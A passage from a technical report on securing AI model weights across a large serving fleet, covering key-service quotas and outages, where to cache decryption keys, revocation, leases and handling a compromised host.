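Providers don't always refuse requests that exceed a quota. Since February 2026, Google has served extra requests for software and hardware keys when it has spare capacity, though it strictly enforces the quota for external keys. AWS will raise the quota for standard keys on request. In July 2024, it doubled its default quotas (AWS, 2024), so older guides give half the current values.

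One request per host fits every limit in the table. All 5,000 hosts could send their requests to one region in the same second without exceeding AWS's lowest standard quota. A company that uses a model key therefore doesn't need a cache to stay within its quota.

The lowest request limits mostly apply to companies that want more control over their wrapping keys. A custom key store on AWS keeps those keys in the customer's own hardware modules or outside AWS, and Google's external keys stay with an outside key manager. A company that shares Pattern Labs and Anthropic's distrust of provider-run key services might choose one of these options, and would then have the most reason to make few requests.

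Other teams can also use up the quota. AWS counts every request from an account in a region, including those that S3 makes when somebody downloads encrypted files. A data-analysis job in the same account could therefore delay the release of model keys. To avoid this, the serving hosts would need their own account. Moving only the wrapping keys to a separate account wouldn't help, because AWS counts each request against the quota of the caller's account. Google instead counts it against the quota of the project that contains the key.

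Server-side encryption can produce far more requests. AWS says S3 normally calls the KMS for every request on an encrypted file, and a fast loader may fetch each file in many pieces. With 16 MiB pieces, each host makes 59,800 requests. A ten-minute restart would cause 299 million KMS calls, or about 166,000 a second in each region, which exceeds AWS's largest default quota.

### Money and time

Request charges are too small to justify caching. AWS charges $0.03 per 10,000 requests, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* lists the same price for most keys. Restarting the example fleet costs $3 with separate file keys and 1.5 cents with a model key. Only the piecewise S3 downloads are expensive, at about $900 per restart.

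The delay is probably small too, although AWS, Google and Microsoft don't state response times in their quota documents. The best published figures are for the KMS that Google built for its own services, which is separate from the one it sells. *High Availability in the Internal Google Key Management System (KMS)* (Kanagala, Möller et al., 2018) reports that it answered 99.9% of requests in under 200 microseconds. InfoQ's *Secrets at Planet-Scale* (2019), an account of a later talk by a Google developer, gives 6 milliseconds. At 6 milliseconds each, 200 requests in a row would take 1.2 seconds, while a host in the example fleet needs at least 100 seconds to download its weights.

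Attestation adds steps to each release, so those figures don't apply to a key broker. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* for its Kubernetes design lists the delay from attestation and key release among the measurements operators should take, but gives no typical value.

### When the key service fails

Google's internal KMS caused a large outage on 24 January 2014. Each team kept its own KMS settings, and an automatic job merged them into one file for all the KMS servers. Kanagala and colleagues explain that the job read an incorrect copy of the source files and produced a truncated file. Google pushed that file to every server at once, and Gmail and other services failed. Weiss (2014), in *Google Explains Cause of Service Outages Last Friday*, put the outages at 30 to 60 minutes, while InfoQ reported up to two hours.

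Google concluded that its KMS had become a single point of failure that services needed at startup and often while running. The company stopped sending changes to all servers at once, isolated the regions from one another, and made the KMS depend on fewer other systems. Kanagala and colleagues reported no downtime in the following four years.

Google's design relies on copies of wrapping keys that stay inside the KMS. About 10,000 KMS processes keep these keys in memory and together answer some 10 million requests a second. Because a wrapping key never changes once created, any server with a copy can answer any request. Copying the keys this way made the service reliable without letting more machines outside it hold keys long-term.

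A KMS outage affects the example fleet gradually. Hosts already serving have the weights in memory and can continue. The company replaces about 21 hosts an hour, and the replacements can't start during the outage. After two hours, about 42 hosts are missing, or 0.8% of the fleet. The company also can't add hosts if traffic rises. An outage is serious if it coincides with a restart of the whole fleet, because then no host can load the model.

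If the KMS fails in only one region, a host can send its wrapped key to another region. Trail of Bits recommends multi-Region keys for systems that must survive a regional outage. With one request per host, the neighbouring region would receive only about 3 extra requests a second during a ten-minute restart. This handles regional failures without cached keys, but it wouldn't have helped in 2014, when the KMS failed everywhere.

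A cached key may not be enough to start a host. In June 2025, a faulty quota policy disrupted Google Cloud worldwide. According to *One Bad Configuration, One Global Outage*, a post on the personal blog ordep.dev, the policy crashed the system that checks quotas and access for Google's services. ByteByteGo's *How the Google Cloud Outage Crashed the Internet* says the platform came to a standstill within minutes. During such a failure, a host might be unable to download the encrypted weights from the object store, so it would need a local copy of them as well as the key.

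Retries can cause a second failure during recovery. The same blog reports that repeated retries overwhelmed Google's system as it came back. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault throttling guidance* recommends waiting 1 second before retrying a refused request, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds after further refusals. If thousands of hosts fail at the same moment and follow this schedule exactly, they also retry at the same moment, so each should add a random delay.

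### Where to keep the key

An operator can cache a key in at least six places. The table assumes that serving hosts have no TEE.

| Place | Who can read the key | What the cached key survives | Record of later uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the serving program | Root on the host; programs allowed to inspect its memory | Reloading the weights, but not the program's exit | None in the KMS log |
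| Node agent | Root on the host; any pod the agent accepts | A pod restart, but not a host restart | None in the KMS log; the agent can keep its own |
| Memory-backed file | Root on the host; programs with permission to read the file | A program restart, but not a host restart | None in the KMS log |
| Kubernetes secret | Anyone who can read secrets or start pods in the same part of the cluster; cluster administrators | Restart and replacement of hosts | None in the KMS log; Kubernetes can log reads of the secret |
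| Local disk | Root on the host; anyone with the disk, a snapshot or a backup, unless the disk is encrypted | A host restart, but not replacement | None in the KMS log |
| Regional proxy | The proxy's administrators; any host it accepts | Restart and replacement of hosts, while the proxy runs | None in the KMS log; the proxy can log each request |

A *node agent* is a program that fetches the key once and passes it to several pods on its host. This saves requests when a host runs many pods, but each host in the example fleet runs only one serving program. An agent there would help mainly when that program crashed during an outage. The agent's rules also control which pods may have the key, so a mistake in them could give the key to another program on the host.

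A memory-backed file looks like an ordinary file but is kept in main memory. It is simple to use because a restarted program can read it again. However, Linux can move its contents to swap, which would put the key on disk.

A Kubernetes secret is a small value that the cluster stores centrally and supplies to pods. By default, Kubernetes keeps these values unencrypted in its database, so a key stored this way would also be in the database's backups. Even if the company encrypts the database, the control plane can still read the key. This conflicts with attested designs, which treat the control plane as untrusted.

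A *regional proxy* fetches the key from the KMS and distributes it to all the hosts in a region. Microsoft recommends this pattern for programs on many machines that need the same secret, and says to keep the secret only in memory. For weights, the proxy replaces the KMS in controlling which hosts get the key, so it needs equally strict checks. If the company uses attested release, the proxy should run in a TEE and verify each host's attestation.

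The first three places can all be inside a confidential VM, which hides the key from root on the physical host. A key on the VM's disk needs further encryption, so the VM has to get another key to read it.

Caches that hold keys only in memory are safer, but they help least in the worst outages. If a region loses power, its hosts lose both the keys and the weights they held in memory. They can then restart without the KMS only if the key was also on disk, in a Kubernetes secret or at a proxy that kept running. But if the key is on the same disk as the encrypted weights, encryption no longer protects them when the disk is stolen.

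A memory cache helps when something like a bad software update crashes the serving program across the fleet but leaves the machines running. The company can reduce the risk of such a crash by updating a few hosts at a time, and it can postpone planned restarts until the KMS is working.

### Limits on cached keys

The AWS Encryption SDK, a library for encrypting data within a program, has a cache for data keys. AWS's *Data key caching* (2026) advises customers to use this cache cautiously, and only if they can't meet their performance goals otherwise. Newer versions of the library offer a different cache, the KMS Hierarchical keyring, but only that keyring can decrypt the data it encrypts.

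The standard cache keeps its entries in memory. AWS's *Data key caching details* explains that an entry created during decryption contains the plaintext data key. When the program needs a key, the library looks for a matching entry, checks it against the operator's limits, and calls the KMS if it finds no valid match. AWS's *Setting cache security thresholds* describes three limits:

| Limit | Default | Effect on a host that only decrypts |
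|---|---|---|
| Age of the entry | None; the operator must choose a value | Ends use of the cached key after that time |
| Messages encrypted with the key | About 4.3 billion (2³²) | None |
| Bytes encrypted with the key | About 9.2 × 10¹⁸ (2⁶³ − 1) | None |

The message and byte limits restrict how much data a program encrypts under one key, which limits how much a thief can read with that key. AWS prefers the byte limit when messages vary widely in size, or when a large leak would be much worse than a small one. But serving hosts don't encrypt anything. The company has already encrypted the whole terabyte under one model key, so a thief who gets that key can read all of it, however few files the host has opened.

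These two limits could still matter on the machine that encrypts a new model. With a limit of 50 GB per key, for example, that machine would split the model among about 20 data keys, though a thief on any host could collect them all.

Of the cache's limits, only the age limit helps on a serving host, and it can be short. AWS's *Data key caching example code*, which encrypts small records, sets it to 300 seconds. If all 200 files used the same data key, a host that loaded the model within 300 seconds would call the KMS once. The library reuses a key only for requests with the same encryption context, so including each file's number in the context would raise the number of calls back to 200.

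If a host loads the model once in its average life of ten days and keeps the key for 300 seconds, the key is in memory for 0.03% of the host's life. An attacker who gains root after those 300 seconds has to request the key again, which leaves an unexplained entry in the KMS log, whereas copying a cached key would leave no entry.

Software on the host enforces the age limit on cached keys, so an attacker with root can ignore the limit or copy the key while the weights load. AWS sets no maximum, so an operator can also make the age limit so long that it has no effect.

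### Bucket keys

The S3 bucket keys described earlier put the cache in the storage service instead of on the host. Most requests then never reach the KMS, even if the example company's hosts download the weights in thousands of pieces.

The saving used to be smaller for large groups of servers because S3 fetched a new bucket key for every login session, even when all the sessions used the same role. AWS's *Enhance savings for read-heavy workloads with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* describes the change that ended this. In the workloads AWS examined, the reduction in KMS requests rose from 55% to as much as 99%.

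Serving hosts never receive the bucket key, so an attacker on a host can't steal it. However, the company has weaker control over access because, according to AWS, S3 doesn't check the key policy again for requests that use an existing bucket key. If the company removes the serving role from the key policy, hosts might still be able to download readable weights until S3 discards the bucket key, and AWS doesn't say how long that takes. To prevent this, the company would also have to remove the role's permission to read the bucket.

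### The chance that one host leaks the key

Every host in the example fleet receives the same model key, so one leak exposes the weights for all of them. Suppose each host has an independent chance p of leaking the key in a given month. The chance that at least one of N hosts leaks it is:

`P = 1 − (1 − p)^N`

If p is 1 in 100,000 and N is 5,000, P is about 4.9% a month. P depends strongly on p, as the table shows. The last column is for a company that keeps the same model key all year.

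| Monthly chance per host | Fleet's chance in a month | Fleet's chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 99.8% |

These values of p are illustrations, since nobody has published a measured rate for serving hosts. The formula is more useful for comparing designs. If the risk were proportional to the time a key spends in memory, keeping it for five minutes instead of ten days would divide p by 2,880 and cut the fleet's monthly chance from 4.9% to about 0.002%. The real improvement would be smaller, because some attackers would be present during loading and others could request the key again.

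Caching on disk has the opposite effect, because a disk can leak its contents after the host has left the fleet. Over 30 days, 15,000 replacements bring the number of hosts that have held the key to 20,000. With the same p for each host, the chance of a leak is 18%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because the hosts run the same software under the same role and have the same administrators. A flaw in the serving program or a stolen administrator account could expose thousands of hosts at once. If leaks always happened on every host together, the fleet's chance of a leak would be the same as a single host's, 1 in 100,000. So for a given p, treating the hosts as independent tends to overstate the fleet's chance of a leak.

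In practice, an estimate of p based on isolated incidents would probably leave out these shared causes. If c is the monthly chance of one, the formula becomes:

`P = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)^N`

With c at 1%, P rises from 4.9% to 5.8%. Giving the key to half as many hosts would halve the risk from isolated leaks but hardly change c. Reviewing the serving program and restricting the accounts that control the fleet help more against shared causes.

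### Refusing to start without the key service

A system *fails closed* if it refuses to run when it can't complete a security check. For NVIDIA's design with whole confidential VMs, *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires the workload to stop when the KMS is down or denies a request, and to give the operator an error describing what went wrong. In another test, the owner disables the model's key, and the service must then fail during startup instead of running with "stale access". A host that started from a cached key would fail this test.

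NVIDIA's Kubernetes design has similar tests. One checks that a pod gets no key if the *collateral* has expired. Collateral is the signed data from chip makers that a verifier uses to check evidence. It isn't secret, so the operator can keep an up-to-date local copy to make such refusals rarer.

NVIDIA leaves operators to keep the key broker and any outside KMS available. This is a serious omission for a fleet that fails closed, since each host depends on those services to start. An operator would need several copies of the broker in each region and a way to use another region's copies.

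Microsoft's general advice for Key Vault is nearly the opposite, to reuse a secret from memory and read it again only when the cached copy stops working, for example after the secret has been changed. This suits a database password, because the database rejects an old one. But a data key keeps working on every copy of the files it encrypted, so a host that followed this advice would never call the KMS again.

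According to Microsoft, Azure's own services cache the keys they unwrap with customers' wrapping keys, but periodically check whether they still have permission, which takes only a few requests an hour. If 5,000 serving hosts each checked four times an hour, they would make about 6 requests a second. The company would then have to decide how long a host may keep the key when it can't complete the check, and a lease sets that limit.

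Failing closed seems acceptable for the example fleet in ordinary conditions. A two-hour outage takes less than 1% of the hosts out of service, and the fleet can easily use a second region because each host makes only one request. The choice is harder for a company that has a single region or must recover quickly from a power failure even if the KMS is still down. An attested regional proxy would suit either company better than keys on every host's disk, because it exposes fewer machines and can still start replacements.

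### Measurements that would decide it

A company can use records of how long its KMS or key broker has been unreachable, and how many hosts needed a key during that time, to estimate the serving time lost by failing closed. If it replaces r hosts an hour, an outage of L hours loses r × L² / 2 host-hours, because the number of missing hosts grows steadily. The example fleet would lose 42 host-hours in a two-hour outage. If the whole fleet restarts at the beginning of the same outage, the loss is 10,000 host-hours, about 240 times as much.

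The company therefore needs to know how often large restarts and KMS failures happen together, as well as the average outage rate. The two may share a cause, such as a network fault that crashes serving programs and cuts off the KMS. Such events are rare, so one company's records may contain none. Providers could help by publishing how long their key services were unavailable in each region.

The company could fill part of the gap with a controlled test in which it blocks a group of hosts from the KMS, restarts some of the serving programs, reboots some machines and replaces others. It should count how many hosts can load the model in each case, with and without a cached key, and then measure the burst of requests when access returns. If most hosts that need a key are replacements, as in the example fleet on a normal day, a cache on each host would expose the key for longer and help almost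 none of them load the model.

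## What revocation can achieve when hosts come and go

*Revocation* can mean at least five things. A company can bar one host from new key releases, disable the wrapping key, retire a version of the model, remove a software measurement or hardware platform from the reference values, or make a running host erase its key and weights. Only erasure directly affects a host that has already loaded the model.

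| Act | Effect on new key requests | Effect on a host that has already loaded the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bar one host | That host gets no key | None until it restarts |
| Disable the wrapping key | No host can unwrap any data key under it | None until it restarts |
| Retire a model version | No host gets that version's key | None until it restarts or the company makes it switch versions |
| Withdraw a measurement or platform | Hosts with that software or hardware get no key | None until it has to attest again |
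| Make a running host erase | None, so the company has to bar the host as well | Loses the key and the weights, if the erasure works |

The KMS can bar a single host only if it can distinguish that host from the others. All 5,000 hosts in the example fleet share a role, so removing that role from the key policy would bar them all. On AWS, a server's temporary role credentials also include the server's identifier, so the company can write a rule that refuses requests from that server alone.

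Disabling the wrapping key stops every replacement host from loading the model. The fleet then shrinks by about 21 hosts an hour, but an intruder on a running host still has the weights.

Retiring a version is mostly a job for deployment software. If version 11 turns out to be unsafe, refusing to release its key keeps it off new hosts, but the company still has to switch the running hosts to another version, which takes 5,000 loads and 5,000 TB of downloads.

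### Rotating, disabling and deleting a wrapping key

Rotating the wrapping key doesn't revoke anyone's access. Rotation creates new key material for wrapping future data keys, but the KMS keeps the old material because it is needed to unwrap existing ones. In the earlier notation, after the company starts wrapping new keys under a replacement for KW, a request to unwrap `W = Wrap(KW, K, context)` still returns K. Trail of Bits warns that this is also true when a company rotates a wrapping key because someone has compromised it.

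To cut off the old wrapping key, the company would have to wrap K under a separate key and then disable the old one. AWS's ReEncrypt operation can do the rewrapping, but it doesn't support attestation. According to Trail of Bits, the only operations that do are the five that generate a data key, generate a key pair, decrypt, derive a shared secret, or produce random bytes. All five return something secret, which the KMS can encrypt with the enclave's public key. ReEncrypt returns only ciphertext, which is probably why AWS left it out.

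Trail of Bits therefore advises designing the system so that it never needs ReEncrypt to rotate data keys. Rewrapping wouldn't help against a thief who already has K anyway, because it doesn't change K.

Disabling a wrapping key makes KMS requests that use it fail almost immediately, but it doesn't affect data keys until something next uses the wrapping key, according to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*. *Deleting KMS CMKs*, a set of personal study notes on AWS, gives the example of EBS, Amazon's virtual-disk service, which holds a disk's data key in memory while the disk is in use. The disk therefore keeps working after its owner has scheduled the wrapping key for deletion. A serving host depends on the wrapping key even less, because once it has loaded the weights, it doesn't need the data key either.

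Deleting a key is permanent, so AWS imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which nobody can use the key but the owner can cancel the deletion. Alibaba Cloud's *Impact of CMK status on API operations* describes a similar arrangement, in which neither disabled keys nor keys awaiting deletion can be used to encrypt or decrypt.

Scheduling a key for deletion has the same immediate effect on key release as disabling it. But an administrator, or anyone who compromises or bribes one, can re-enable a disabled key, while nobody can restore a key that has been deleted at the end of the waiting period.

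### How long a change takes to spread

A KMS runs on many servers, and a change doesn't reach all of them at once. According to AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*, a change usually spreads in less than a few seconds but sometimes takes several minutes. Yandex Cloud's *Key consistency* gives a delay of up to three hours for deactivating a key or scheduling its destruction. In three hours, the example company would start about 62 replacement hosts, and some or all of them might still get the key.

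Removing permissions can block the use of a key faster than disabling it. Permission changes take effect within seconds, so Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency* recommends removing permissions to block the use of a newly disabled key version while the disabled state spreads.

Other software between the KMS and the host can add delay. ServiceNow, a business software company, lets customers encrypt their data under their own AWS keys. ServiceNow's *Change the status of an AWS KMS Key* says a background job checks the status of these keys every 30 minutes, so the service can take that long to detect that a customer has disabled one.

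Attested release can also rely on caches. NVIDIA's licence terms for its attestation products (2025) describe Trust Outpost, software that caches NVIDIA's reference values and the status of its certificates. Until such a cache fetches the new status, a broker that relies on it could accept a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked.

An operator can confirm that a change has taken effect by repeating, in each region, the test requests described earlier until the KMS consistently refuses them.

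### When to encrypt the weights again

Suppose an intruder has copied the data key from one host. The company can generate a new data key, re-encrypt the terabyte of weights and delete the old files. Whether this helps depends on what else the intruder has.

| The thief has | Effect of encrypting again | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The old data key but no old ciphertext | Protects the weights, once the company has deleted every old encrypted copy | Blocking access to the old copies in the meantime |
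| The old ciphertext but no data key | None on the stolen copy | Disabling and then deleting the old wrapping key |
| Both | None | Nothing |
| The plaintext weights | None | Nothing |

Only the thief in the first row loses anything. In the second row, destroying the old wrapping key is the useful step, because the thief may be waiting for a chance to unwrap the data key. Before destroying it, the company has to move its replacement hosts to files encrypted under a new key, or they won't be able to load the model.

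Encrypting the weights takes little time. At the 31 GiB per second that tensorizer reports for loading encrypted weights, processing a terabyte would take about 30 seconds. Uploading it at 80 gigabits per second would take another 100 seconds per region. Hosts that are already serving don't have to reload, since the weights haven't changed.

Deleting the old copies is harder. They may be in three regional stores, caches, backups and the earlier file versions that an object store can keep automatically. The thief's key still opens any copy the company misses.

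If a company uses a model key to wrap 200 file keys, replacing only the model key avoids re-encrypting the weights, but it doesn't revoke file keys that an intruder on a host may have copied. Those keys stay valid until the company re-encrypts the files. The company also has to remove the intruder first, or the compromised host can request the new key the next time it loads the model.

### Hosts that are already running

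Checks at start-up can't stop a host that has already passed them. NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", which adds no delay to individual requests. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* lists seven requirements for its design with whole confidential VMs, and none of them requires a host to attest again after it has received the key.

NVIDIA's disabled-key test has the same gap, because NVIDIA expects decryption to fail only "during boot or startup". All 5,000 hosts could keep serving weights they had loaded a minute earlier, and the fleet would still pass. In the Kubernetes design, NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* defines emergency disablement as stopping key release, which does not affect hosts that already have the key. NVIDIA also asks operators to record who disabled release, why, what was affected and how they will approve recovery.

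Ordinary replacement removes these hosts eventually. If the company replaces 10% of its hosts at random each day, the share of the original hosts left after d days is:

`f = 0.9^d`

About half of the original 5,000 hosts are still running after 6.6 days, and about 212 after 30 days. The expected number falls below one after 81 days. The remaining hosts still have the data key if they cached it, and they still have the weights even if they erased the key after loading.

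The company could do much better by replacing its oldest hosts first. At the same 500 replacements a day, the last original host would be gone after ten days. This requires changing only the deployment software, though cloud providers also reclaim servers on their own schedule.

In an emergency, the company can ask its cloud provider to shut a host down. An intruder with root on a rented server can't stop the provider from switching it off, so a shutdown erases data more dependably than asking software on the host to delete its own data. This also works for confidential VMs and their GPUs. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* says that any readable temporary files stay inside the protected VM and that shutting down the VM cleans them up. Stopping only the serving program might leave those files behind.

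Shutdown works if the company knows which host to stop and can stop it. Leases are for situations where either condition fails.

### How a lease works

A host with a lease loses its permission unless the lease is renewed. The Weight Custody Manifest, OPAQUE's signed release policy, uses leases. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains in his Agentic AI Foundation article that a host must renew on a set schedule, and that if its permission lapses it must stop serving and wipe its key. This matters most for weights on customers' machines, which the model's builder can't switch off. Help Net Security reports that a builder can withdraw access later, and the lease is how that withdrawal would affect a host that is already running.

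A company could apply the same idea to its own fleet. With one-hour leases renewed every 30 minutes, one cycle would go like this:

1. At 10:00, the host attests, and the broker gives it the data key and a lease that ends at 11:00.
2. At 10:30, the host asks for a renewal and attests again.
3. The broker checks the host against its current lists and extends the lease to 11:30.
4. If the broker refuses or doesn't answer, the host can keep trying until 11:00. It must then stop serving and erase both the key and the weights.

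The weights have to go too, because a host that still has them can answer requests without the key.

With leases, company decisions that normally affect only new key requests can also reach running hosts. If the company has barred a host, retired its model version or withdrawn its measurement, the broker can refuse to renew the lease, and the host must stop. Renewal doesn't detect a break-in, however, because a host that an intruder took over after launch still reports the approved measurement.

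### The longest time a host can keep serving

A revoked host can keep serving for longer than its lease. Suppose the company decides at noon to revoke a host. The decision takes some time to reach every copy of the broker, and the host may renew just before it arrives. It then has a full new lease. If its clock runs slow, it will stop late, and the erasure itself also takes time. The longest possible use after the decision is therefore:

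`longest use = lease + policy delay + clock error + erasure time`

A host barred at 12:00 stops by 13:08 if its lease lasts one hour, the policy change takes five minutes to spread, the clock error is one minute, and the host needs two minutes to finish current requests and erase the memory. If the policy change took three hours to spread, the most that Yandex Cloud allows for its key service, the same host could serve until 16:03. Shortening the lease to ten minutes would then make little difference. A broker with its own list of barred hosts could avoid the policy delay because it wouldn't have to wait for the KMS.

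An attacker can cause clock errors much larger than a minute. Siddique says deployment teams need to connect leases to a suitable time source. A confidential VM that gets its time from the physical host depends on a machine the attacker may control. The attacker could slow the VM's clock, or pause the VM and resume it later as if no time had passed.

Renewals put little load on the broker. If 5,000 hosts each renew every 30 minutes, the broker receives about 2.8 requests a second. The table shows the effects of other choices, including how long the fleet could keep running if the broker failed everywhere.

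| Lease | Renewed every | Renewals per second | First hosts stop after | All hosts have stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 17 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2.8 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 17 | 55 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 1.4 | 23 hours | 24 hours |

When the broker fails, the first hosts to stop are those that were about to renew. They can keep running for the length of the lease minus the interval between renewals. Renewing more often therefore lets the fleet survive a longer outage without lengthening the lease.

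### What a broker outage costs

The example fleet loses about 42 host-hours in the two-hour outage when keys are released only at start-up. If it used one-hour leases renewed every 30 minutes, the same outage would stop the whole fleet. Hosts would stop at an even rate between the 30th and the 60th minute, so each would lose 75 minutes on average, and the fleet would lose about 6,250 host-hours, roughly 150 times as much.

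The loss continues after the broker recovers. Each host that erased its weights when its lease expired has to download a terabyte again. If all 5,000 downloaded at the full 80 gigabits per second, the object stores would have to supply 400 terabits per second, so many hosts would probably wait much longer than the minimum of 100 seconds.

A broker outage of 30 minutes, the shortest figure given for Google's 2014 failure, would stop almost no hosts, while one of 60 minutes would stop them all. An attacker could therefore shut down the service by blocking the broker for an hour.

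If hosts could extend their own leases during an outage, an intruder could cut a host off from the broker and keep its lease alive indefinitely. It would be safer to run brokers in several regions and let hosts renew with any of them. The brokers also have to be independent enough that one bad configuration change can't disable them all.

### Stale identities and old reference values

When hosts are constantly replaced, records of the old ones accumulate. Suppose deployment software adds each new host to the broker's list of approved hosts, and nobody removes the old ones. After 30 days, the list has 20,000 entries for 5,000 current hosts. After a year, it has 187,500 entries, 97% of them for hosts that no longer exist.

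A thief who copied a host's private key or credentials before the company replaced the host can still present them afterwards. Temporary cloud credentials usually stop working within hours, but a certificate that lasts a year gives the thief much longer. One remedy is to issue certificates that expire with the lease, since a host that no longer exists won't renew.

A rented server goes back into the provider's pool after use and may return to the fleet later under a new name. If the company suspects that someone has extracted the machine's attestation key, it has to bar the chip, because a bar on the old name won't keep the machine out.

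Reference values pile up for a different reason. Operators want to be able to undo updates. In its change-control table, NVIDIA tells them to register new measurements after each change and to "preserve rollback values". With a new serving image every week, the example company would add 52 measurements a year. If it also approved four firmware versions, a verifier that checked the two lists separately would accept 208 combinations, most of them never tested. Registering each measurement with an expiry date would force the company to decide whether it still needed the old image.

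Leases make this clean-up riskier because withdrawing last week's image then stops hosts that are still running it, whereas without leases it affects only hosts that start later. If the company relied on random replacement to spread a new image, 48% of its hosts would still have the old one after seven days. Withdrawing the old image's measurement then would take about 2,400 hosts out of service in little more than an hour. The company therefore has to finish the rollout before it withdraws the old measurement, unless the old image is dangerous enough to justify the outage.

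### One compromised host, from detection to closure

Suppose a monitoring system reports at 10:00 that one host in the example fleet has sent data to an unknown address. The fleet uses attested release and one-hour leases. An intruder has broken into the serving program, so the TEE doesn't hide the weights from them.

The security team first bars the host from new key releases and renewals. It does this before shutting the host down because the intruder may have copied the host's credentials and could use them to start the same flawed image elsewhere. The team then sends test requests until every region refuses them.

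Next, the team cuts the host's network connection and decides whether to keep the host running. Shutting it down would destroy any evidence in memory of what the intruder did. However, NVIDIA's design gives operators no way to log in to the protected workload, so the team might be unable to read that evidence. The team has to decide within the hour, because the lease will lapse by then and the host's software should then erase the memory. If the team has no way to examine the host, it should shut the host down immediately.

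NVIDIA asks for the log of each key release to include the VM's identity, the image version, the measurement, the policy version and the time. The team can use these logs to see when the host received the key and to find other hosts with the same image. If the intruder used a flaw in the serving program, all 4,999 other hosts could be vulnerable. The company then has to build a corrected image, register its measurement, replace the hosts and withdraw the old measurement.

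The team should also assume that the thief has the data key, because a key is too small for traffic records to rule out its theft. The team then searches the access logs of the object stores and backups for downloads that don't match a known host. If it finds none, encrypting the weights under a new data key and deleting the old copies is worth the effort. If someone took the encrypted files, the company should treat the weights as stolen.

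The team can close the case when the host is gone, its credentials have expired, every other host has the corrected image, and the old data key can't decrypt any file the company still stores. The rule that bars the host should stay in place at least until the credentials expire.

None of this recovers a key or weights that the intruder copied before 10:00. A lease limits the intruder's time on the host after the company decides to revoke, but the intruder may have had days before that. If detection took three days, cutting the lease from 24 hours to one hour would reduce the intruder's maximum time on the host from about 96 hours to 73. Either is more than enough time to send out a terabyte at 1 gigabit per second.

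The lease added almost nothing in this example because the team knew which host to stop and could stop it. It would have helped more if the deployment system had lost track of the host, or if the host had been on a customer's premises. Even then, the intruder, who controlled the serving program, might have been able to disable the code that counts down the lease and erases the memory. A lease is most reliable against an outsider who can't change the software inside the TEE, such as a customer's administrator who wants to keep using the model after losing permission.

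Hardware could make a lease's expiry harder to evade. If an accelerator kept the weights encrypted in memory, as the proposed Tessera design does, it could discard its key when the lease ends. Current NVIDIA GPUs have a setting called the *ready-state* that might offer a rough substitute. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, if software sets it to 0 after attestation, the GPU driver fails to load until someone resets the whole VM. NVIDIA mentions this as a mistake to avoid, and someone would have to test whether it interrupts a program already using the GPU.

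### Testing whether leases work

The Weight Custody Manifest's public tests can't show that a real host has erased its key. Siddique acknowledges that a state change in a Python program doesn't prove that production memory is clear.

A better test would load a model containing recognisable values, let the lease expire, and then search the host's main memory, accelerator memory and disks for those values and for the data key. In a confidential VM, the search program must run inside the VM because the hardware prevents outside tools from reading its memory. Testers should repeat the test after crashing the serving program, pausing the VM, slowing its clock and cutting it off from the broker. They should also give an attacker root inside the VM and see whether the lease still stops the host from serving.

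A fleet-scale trial can start cheaply with 5,000 simulated hosts, which need no accelerators to send renewals. With one-hour leases renewed every 30 minutes, blocking the broker for 20 minutes should stop no hosts, 45 minutes should stop about half, and 90 minutes should stop all of them. Measuring recovery requires real hosts, because most of the delay will come from thousands of them downloading the weights at once.

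The company should also check its records for hosts that it decided to stop but couldn't shut down within an hour. If it finds none in a year, a one-hour lease would have added outage risk that year for little benefit.
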